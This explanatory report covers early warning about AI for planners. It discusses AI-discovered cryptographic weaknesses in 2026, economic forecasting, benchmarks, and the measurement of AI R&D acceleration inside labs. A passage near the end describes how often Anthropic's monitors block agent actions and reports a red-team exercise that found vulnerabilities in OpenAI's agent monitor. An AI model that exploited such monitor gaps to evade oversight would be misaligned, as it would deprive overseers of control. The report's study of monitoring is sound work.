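Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented, because there is no way to tell which of the repaired flaws criminals would have found. The case is better evidence that a private warning can reach officials and companies in time to be useful. It gives less reason to expect that this will happen again, because Anthropic held the model back voluntarily.

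### Weaknesses in internet cryptography, autumn 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Governments already planned to replace two widely used families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because a powerful quantum computer could break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematical problems.

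On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Parts of the news had already been coming out for several days. Most of the dates below come from official statements, but those for October and November come from Reuters' anonymous sources, as reprinted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

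| Date | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| Not public | Researchers at the two companies find the weaknesses and tell the US government "promptly" | The companies and some officials |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | The same, as far as outsiders can tell |
| November | Google brings its own cryptography research almost to a halt | Uncertain |
| December 2 | Three US agencies disclose that discoveries exist, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urges a faster switch to post-quantum methods | The public, without details |
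| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is new and valid | The public, without details |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say how they came to find the weaknesses | The public, still without the names of the algorithms |

According to Reuters' sources, all three companies, including OpenAI, paused this research at the NSA's request. If Anthropic paused in response to the discovery, some officials knew about it at least a month before the public did. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how quickly they reported what they found.

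On December 2, the NSA and its two partner agencies stated that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. These positions are compatible because a threat that is neither immediate nor widespread can still arrive before a large organization finishes replacing its encryption. The agencies' wording also does not rule out a danger to a few valuable targets.

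The British agency had no findings of its own. Its chief technology officer told journalists that it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Governments without such a partnership may have had to wait for the press release.

#### What the warning achieved

The clearest effect was on timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and to switch critical systems sooner. Geo News reports that Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also sped up their plans. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, told organizations to move faster and start with their riskiest systems.

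The warning also came in time to influence purchases. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) summarizes the NSA's advice that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A power company that hears this in December can change an order for equipment it would otherwise have had to use for years.

New encryption protects only what people send after they install it, so it can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. To protect secrets that have to last for decades, people therefore need to switch before anyone finds the weaknesses in the old encryption.

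#### The limits of private notice

Telling the government first resembles how security researchers handle a flaw in a program. They tell the manufacturer, which publishes a fix, so users can already protect themselves when attackers learn of the flaw. This method works best when a few people can make the repair. Here, a huge number of organizations have to replace their own encryption, which they cannot do in secret, so the agencies had to tell everyone to hurry without saying exactly why.

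People soon began to guess what the discovery was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA was warning against that it might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian collects these and other fragments. He complains that they leave the public with "breadcrumbs" and could lead to a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak freely.

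There is a good case for naming the algorithm to help organizations that cannot replace everything at once decide where to begin. But naming it would also tell attackers where to look, and an AI system can search for a weakness more easily when its user knows that one exists and roughly where it is. Valsorda's reasoning suggests that official advice may reveal some of this anyway, because attackers can draw inferences about the weakness from any advice specific enough to follow.

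The usefulness of private notice also depends on who receives it. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks foreign codes, and an unpublished weakness is valuable for that work. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, the agency learned nothing new from the companies' reports, and their main effect was to make the secret harder to keep. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is now considering a requirement that companies give it a "first look" at significant findings. This would guarantee early warning for one part of the government, but not for defenders elsewhere.

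The pause in research is harder to defend than the secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. While this research is paused, they may miss the next weakness. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to take charge of decisions about this research.

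If the 90-day estimate also applied to cryptography, a foreign laboratory could find the same weaknesses by early March 2027, even if the 90 days are counted from the December announcement. That is before the date by which Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch, and they are moving faster than most. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in breaking codes, so the real gap could be longer or shorter. Still, a pause makes most sense as a way to gain a few weeks for repairs, because it cannot keep the mathematics secret for as long as the whole internet will take to switch.

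### Transparency before regulation, or instead of it

Some argue that early information lets governments find out whether they need more regulation at all. Pistillo and Stix cite an argument by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo that regulators who know much less than companies may regulate too heavily or too lightly. On this view, a reporting duty is a sensible first law because it is useful whatever the reports show. If they are reassuring, the government can leave companies alone, and if they are alarming, it has grounds to act that a skeptical legislature might accept.

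Critics reply that transparency can replace action. A government with a reporting system can tell voters that it has dealt with AI, and a company that publishes a long risk report can cite it whenever someone proposes a limit. The warning from Casper and colleagues about calls for more evidence also applies here. Barnett goes further, as he thinks the decisive evidence may arrive too late to use.

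A government can wait for evidence before acting if it can act within days, as when it limits a release. It cannot wait with chip tracking or new encryption, because these take a long time to put in place and the evidence may arrive at the same time as the harm. Company reports inform decisions when the law gives an official a deadline to respond and the power to act. Critics of reporting requirements are probably right about reports that are only archived.

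### Warnings that do not lead to action

In the cryptography case, people were slow to act on a warning they had heard. Quantum computers had been a known threat to RSA and elliptic curves for years, and replacement methods were available. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the transition. Yet even Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ many security specialists, had planned to finish their own switch several years later. They changed their plans only after their own models found something wrong with the existing methods.

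Their earlier timetable may have been reasonable. A company that moved first would have paid immediately to replace its encryption, while the quantum threat had no firm date and might have been a decade away. In 2026 the danger unexpectedly came from AI instead, and the slow timetable left less time to respond.

Mixed messages make it easier to put off a response. In the days after the NSA's announcement, Cloudflare's chief executive wrote "Do not underestimate it", while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advice. Some people also confused the news with separate research on the newer post-quantum methods, which Anthropic had published on November 30 and which outside cryptographers judged to be no threat to systems in use. A hospital manager with no training in mathematics could easily have decided to wait until the experts agreed.

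Warnings can also become harder to act on as time passes. Barnett expects businesses, armed forces and ordinary users to come to depend on AI, and AI companies to gain political influence and use it to lobby against restrictions. A government might then receive a clearer warning than it would today but be less able to respond.

A deadline makes delay harder to excuse. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators of US national security systems faced a deadline of January 1, 2027, under the NSA's encryption rules. Most other organizations had only general advice to hurry. According to Soghoian, NIST was still preparing a faster timetable for retiring the old encryption methods.

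## Planning decisions that depend on AI forecasts

Many ordinary decisions take as long to carry out as replacing encryption, and some take longer. A finance ministry, a labor agency, a power company and a student choosing a degree all commit money or time years before they see the result. Each relies on a forecast about AI, even if it is unwritten, because ignoring AI in a plan means assuming that AI will change little.

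| Planner | Decision | Usual lead time | What the planner has to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry or budget office | Taxes, spending and benefit rules | A year for a budget, several for a new tax | How much income will move from wages to profits |
| Education or labor agency | Which courses to fund, and how much to save for unemployment insurance | One to five years | Which occupations will shrink, and how fast |
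| Power or chip supplier | Whether to build a plant | Two to five years, and over ten for some nuclear plants | How much computing customers will pay for |
| Employer or worker | Whom to hire, or what to study | Months for a job opening, years for a degree | Which tasks AI will do well and cheaply enough to replace a person |

These are rough figures, and they vary between countries and projects.

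### Taxes and benefits

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. AI could reduce this revenue even in a growing economy if income shifted from employees to company owners. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, and wages make up 60% of national income. If 5% of national income moves from wages to profits, revenue falls from 24% of national income to 23.25%. The economy would have to grow by an extra 3.2% to make up the difference.

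A budget office that expects too much growth from AI may approve spending the country can't afford. One that underestimates job losses will be unprepared when benefit claims rise and payroll taxes fall at the same time. Governments can revise a budget every year, but they need much longer to design and pass a new tax, so a late forecast does more damage to tax planning than to budgeting.

### Training and unemployment insurance

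A labor agency that wrongly predicts the collapse of an occupation wastes money on retraining and leaves employers in that field short of recruits. If the agency misses a real collapse, its unemployment insurance fund runs down and displaced workers wait for places on retraining courses.

Even with a correct forecast, the agency may not know what to teach. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, cites research on an important past US retraining program whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Other research suggests that technical and health courses are the best choice, and that courses in sales or services probably don't raise wages. But technical occupations seem to be among the most exposed to AI.

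Tawil therefore suggests testing short courses, on-the-job training and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay. Wage insurance requires less foresight than training because the agency has to estimate the total cost but doesn't have to guess which occupation will need people in five years.

### Power plants and chip factories

A supplier that builds too much may be left with an idle plant for decades, and households pay part of the cost through their bills where regulators allow it. If suppliers build too little, data centers are delayed and prices rise for everyone else who needs electricity or chips. A single customer can make a large difference. Tawil notes that the biggest technology companies are funding data centers that will use more power than Los Angeles.

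Demand for power may not rise in step with AI progress. Suppose people use ten times as much AI next year. If researchers cut the computing needed for each task to a third, total demand for computing rises to about 3.3 times its current level. If they cut it to a tenth, demand stays the same. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains in training that vary even more widely. If the computing needed to run models is as uncertain, a power company cannot tell from AI progress alone whether to build more capacity.

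Firm orders are more useful to a supplier than test scores. A supplier can also reduce its risk by asking the data center's owner to pay for part of the plant in advance.

### Hiring and choosing skills

An employer who expects too much of AI may stop hiring junior staff and have too few experienced people several years later. One who expects too little will pay for work that competitors have automated. Employers can adjust their plans a little each year, but a student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will look for work in 2031 and cannot easily change degrees halfway through.

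In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the employment gap for young people in occupations exposed to AI had widened to 19%, although it found no widespread displacement. A student might reasonably avoid these occupations, but if too many did, employers could be short of graduates by 2031.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. This suggests that learning to work with AI may help freelancers earn more. But both companies benefit if people believe that, and larger budgets for AI projects do not show that freelancers as a whole have more work.

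### Evidence that notice helps

Laws that require advance notice of layoffs are a test of whether people can use early information about their jobs. Without them, employers often know about a layoff well before their workers do.

*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) used a Swedish rule to measure the benefit of longer notice. Under many collective agreements, white-collar workers with ten years' service get six more months of notice if they are over 55. People who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 55 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them at that age is probably due to the rule. The study compared workers aged 52 to 58, using layoff records from 2005 to 2016.

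Workers just under 55 received 6.7 months' notice, and those just over 55 received about 2.6 months more. Over the next two years, the older group stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent almost that much less time out of work. They found new jobs no later than the others did. Each extra month of notice also raised their later wages by about 1.7%. Cederlöf and colleagues attribute this to looking for work while still employed, when people can hold out for a better job.

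Notice also has costs. Productivity fell by about a third among workers who knew they were leaving, and some firms delayed layoffs. Cederlöf and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.2 months' earnings per worker, or about 0.3 months' earnings after subtracting the costs. Firms seldom give long notice voluntarily because they bear most of the cost while the worker gets the benefit. AI companies may have a similar reason to keep quiet about a new model, since publicity could help their competitors and most of the benefit of early warning goes to other people.

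The American evidence is weaker. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires private employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. It has many exemptions, and no federal agency enforces it, so workers who don't get notice have to sue.

For years it was unclear whether the law had led to more notice. Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, compared surveys of displaced workers from before and after the law and found at most a small effect, but their data ended in 1991. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, published in 2024, followed the same surveys to 2022. The share of displaced workers with at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–1991 to about 20% in 1992–1993, and stayed there. Many employers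 had not understood the law at first, and few workers had sued.

It is harder to tell whether notice shortened the time Americans spent out of work. *The Effect of Advance Notification of Plant Closings on Unemployment* (Addison and Portugal, 1987) studied plant closings from 1979 to 1984 and found that notice shortened unemployment mainly for workers who did not draw unemployment benefits, especially those who left before the plant closed. But these employers mostly gave notice by choice, and they may have given it to people who would have found work quickly anyway.

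Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, tried to get around this problem by studying seven states that passed their own notice laws between 2003 and 2019. In a sample of 17,086 displaced workers, more than 30 days' notice reduced the chance of a spell without work by 4 to 7 percentage points, and by about 9 points for workers with no education beyond high school. Malik and Rabier found no clear effect on the number of weeks people were unemployed.

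This result is fragile because the state laws raised the share of workers with long notice by only about 4 points, so the comparison depends on a small group. A standard statistical method gave an implausible reduction of 72 to 79 points. The lower figures come from a second method that gives more weight to workers who probably received notice because of the law. The Cleveland Fed found no discernible effect of state laws on the share of workers who got notice, although New York's law made the notice longer.

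The Swedish study is the better guide to what notice can do, but it covers experienced office workers who would have had over six months' notice in any case. An AI forecast is also much vaguer than a layoff letter, which gives one worker the date their job will end. If AI reduced demand for a whole occupation, everyone in it would be looking for other work at the same time, so each would gain less from an early start.

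### What economists disagree about

Planners can't expect economists to settle the question for them. Tawil divides opinion on AI and work into three loose groups:

- The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade.
- The patient expect AI to change work gradually, over several decades or more.
- The excited expect AI to create more opportunities for people than it removes.

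People who are alarmed about AI and people who urge patience disagree first about how quickly AI will improve and how quickly firms will adopt it. Those who are alarmed can point to an OpenAI test of common office tasks, in which expert judges rated a March 2026 model's work as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. Those who urge patience reply that one mistake can be expensive. If a model is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may still have to check everything. They also point out that factories took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity.

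The other dispute is about whether automation creates new jobs. People excited about AI argue that cheaper services attract more customers, and that people who save money on one thing spend it on another. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased their employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. But when demand is fairly fixed, automation can remove jobs, as it did for hand weavers in the early nineteenth century. The better comparison may differ by occupation.

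In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that called for preparation and warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The organizers' announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), counts 16 Nobel laureates among the signatories, while *AI Experts Urge Governments to Prepare for Economic Disruption* (Chakraborty, 2026) counts 15. Chakraborty also names signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 plan for monitoring AI.

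The signatories have different forecasts. In Tawil's paper, Anton Korinek, an organizer on leave at Anthropic, is among the alarmed, the laureate Daron Acemoglu is among the patient, and Erik Brynjolfsson, another organizer, is one of the more cautious members of the excited group. The statement is therefore good evidence that economists with different expectations want governments to prepare, but it is a poor guide to what will happen. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to a newsletter quoted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

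Korinek argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." That is true of a new tax or a power plant, but less true of a benefit that a government can expand within months if officials have already written the rules and tested the payment system.

### High scores and modest growth

The main objection to planning around AI capabilities is that they are a poor guide to the economy, because firms take years to adopt new technology. Comparing results on one demanding AI test with US productivity seems to support this.

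*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include work in architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and the typical one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Trained human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

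In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By March 2026 the record was 4.17%, and in July Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the July increase came from how the models were run. A second AI agent now checked the work and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

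The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. US output per hour outside farming grew by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau's November release put growth in the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, at the low end of the range for the past two years, so these figures show no sign of a boom.

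The comparison is not quite fair, because Fable 5.2 went on sale on November 9, after the third quarter ended. The index also leaves out much of what people do at work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that involved dealing with other people, and some work that was hard to evaluate, such as back-end software development.

A large gain in AI's abilities can also have a small effect at first. Suppose work like that in the index makes up 10% of a country's labor costs and AI can do 40% of it. If firms use AI for a tenth of what it can do, and each use saves half the labor, the total saving is 10% × 40% × 10% × 50%, or 0.2% of labor costs. If firms later used AI for 80% of what it could do, the saving would be 1.6%, even if the technology had not improved.

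Tests can exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary office too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for a particular test, and that tests often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. They gave models some of the regular work of their organization, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

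The objection is right that planners should not read a test score as a forecast of job losses. But slow adoption makes capability data more useful for planning, because it gives planners time to respond. If firms adopted every new model immediately, a ministry that learned of the model's capabilities from a test result would already be too late to prepare.

The delay may also get shorter. In April 2026, Tawil reasonably cited the score of 4.17% as evidence for the patient view. Seven months later, the best score was ten times higher. Anyone who had planned a four-year course around the April figure would have good reason to reconsider the plan, even though the productivity statistics had barely changed.

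### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so their experience gives some idea of what happens after adoption. Two studies from 2026 tracked their output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

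The company got close to its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The gains were largest in newer parts of the code and barely visible in the oldest.

Other organizations will probably take longer. This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

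Code review became the difficult part. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which could mean the automated reviews work well or that some problems take longer to appear.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether writing more code leads to more finished software. They followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software.

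Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. With equal weights on the two inputs, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for one stage is:

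Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the output of the stage, X is the code coming into it and H is the human work. All three start at 1. If X rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, Y rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise Y by no more than 26%. With X at 2.8, Y would rise to about 2.3 if the human work doubled or if AI made reviewers twice as effective.

A planner who looked only at the amount of code would therefore greatly overestimate growth. One who assumed that the 30% figure would last could underestimate it, because better automated review might quickly remove the bottleneck. The company had already begun to automate review.

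More software may not lead people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which could provide some of the benefit.

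### What planners need besides capability data

Test scores show what could become possible, but planners also need to know whether it is happening and where it gets held up. They first need data on cost and reliability, because an employer will not use a model that costs more than a person or needs constant checking. They then need data on how firms actually use AI. A yes-or-no survey question about AI use cannot distinguish a company that has automated a department from one where a few people write emails with a chatbot.

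Planners then need to know what firms do with the time AI saves. If two insurance companies automated the same half of a claims handler's job, one might handle twice as many claims while the other dismissed half of its claims staff. Their use of AI would look identical, but wages, hiring and output in the affected occupations would show the difference, so Tawil wants researchers to combine these figures with data on AI use.

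Each planner would use a different part of an AI forecast. A budget office would look mainly at wages and profits, and a power company at construction plans and signed orders. A student would want to know which junior jobs employers in the area still fill, and a national average may not help much.

Tawil also wants researchers to set thresholds in advance that would trigger stronger measures, as in safety policy. No single figure is both early and reliable enough to justify a large program, so a labor ministry could open a small retraining scheme when AI began to pass realistic tests of an occupation's work, and expand it if employers then cut junior hiring for two quarters in a row.

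## Measuring progress inside AI companies

A ministry that plans to act once AI reaches a certain level of capability needs someone to measure whether it has. Two independent groups, METR and Epoch AI, do much of this work. METR tests what frontier models can do without human help, and Epoch AI combines test results from many sources. Both can study any model on sale, but they need a company's help to learn about one it has not released.

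The most useful quantity to measure inside AI companies for early warning is AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI doubles the pace of research, a company makes two years of progress in one, and a government that expected twelve months to prepare for a new ability would have six.

### Time horizons

METR works out time horizons by comparing models with people. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

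P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and b sets how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%.

On November 20, 2026, METR published new figures in a post on the AI abilities that matter most for AI research. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. (Those two lengths would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they come from different tasks, so they are a poor basis for a growth rate.)

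Governments can get advance warning by extending the trend. If it holds, around September 2027 public models will be able to do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 hours of work. An agency can identify which attacks or jobs consist of tasks that long and start preparing for them.

A 50% success rate is enough for some uses and not for others. If b is 1, a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes just under seven hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A hacker can fail half the time and try again. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* points out that a business relying on a model that failed that often would not last long. The same time horizon is therefore a more urgent signal for a security agency than for a labor ministry.

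Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people works less well as models improve. Tasks that take a person several days are expensive to create and time, so there are few of them, and the estimates for the best models become very uncertain. Joel Becker of METR told Coast FM in early 2026 that the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements. By November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, and human working time is a poor measure for a model that does the job better than people do.

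METR's results on the longest tasks also rely on answers that a computer can check, which much research does not have. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but progress on those is harder to put on a scale.

It is also unclear which time horizon should worry anyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon that would take, or whether any finite one would be enough. They turned instead to how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns.

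### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is useful only for a while, because models soon go from scoring almost nothing on it to getting almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one long scale. Todd puts the number of benchmarks at 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Epoch gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best explain all the scores it has:

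score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The letter *a* stands for how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can appear on the scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results connect their benchmarks.

In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its capabilities index, five points above the previous record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the increase equaled about four months of progress at that rate. A company can calculate its own version of the index for a model still in training, which would give officials weeks or months of notice before a release.

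The formula also shows why a test stops separating strong models once it becomes too easy, or saturates. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one five units above scores 99.3%. On a test with 200 questions, the difference between those last two scores is about two answers, which luck or a mistake in the answer key could produce. Epoch therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

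A single score is convenient for tracking the overall pace of AI progress but much less so for deciding what to do, because two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. A bank, for example, needs to know specifically how well a model can hack.

### Anthropic's September measures

Neither of these measures shows how much of a company's internal work AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the company's own figures for how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

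The first measure uses six automation levels that Epoch AI proposed, AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people do the work without AI. At the next levels, AI first assists people and then collaborates with them. At AL4, the AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. At AL5, it needs no human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

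By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be much larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people may use the time they save to check the AI's work.

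The obvious weakness is that a Claude model may overrate Claude's contribution, and a second Claude model could share the bias. Written records also capture code changes better than conversations, so they may miss one in which two researchers drop a bad idea and save a month of work. Anthropic could test the ratings at little expense by asking staff to rate a random sample of tasks. If staff rated 300 tasks and estimated a 26% share, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

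The steep rise since February is harder to dismiss than the level, because a rater that always scores too high by the same amount would still measure the change correctly. But the rise would be misleading if staff had simply begun to record more of their work with AI.

To measure oversight, Anthropic counted how often its monitoring systems intervened. One system checks what AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person.

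These counts leave out whatever the monitors missed, so a low rate of blocked actions could mean well-behaved agents or a poor monitor. Testers can find out which by attacking the monitor. The research groups METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected working systems.

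The third measure is the computing power that went to AI research and to safety between July 13 and 20. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share is a poor guide to overall effort. A single week is also a short period to measure, because the company's large training runs start and stop. Regular measurements would be more useful because they would show whether safety's share was shrinking.

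### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began work inside Anthropic a month before the company published these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team METR sent amounted to about two and a half full-time people, stayed from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. The team also saw data on each stage of training, test scores for internal models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes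 that the team did not have unrestricted use of the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, from a system card | About 1.7 times |
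| METR's main AECI estimate, with newer internal models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's results under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The newer internal scores make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. Outsiders could not have known in October that the internal scores weakened it, however carefully they studied the models on sale.

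The figure of 1.4 is the best reason for doubt. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public data do not show which explanation is right.

METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

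All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to other work. AP (2026) soon reported, without this qualification, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A finance minister could easily take that to mean twice the effect on the economy.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

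Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure and for finding no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so readers have almost no way to check either conclusion. They can at least examine the AECI trend and the different ways of analyzing it.

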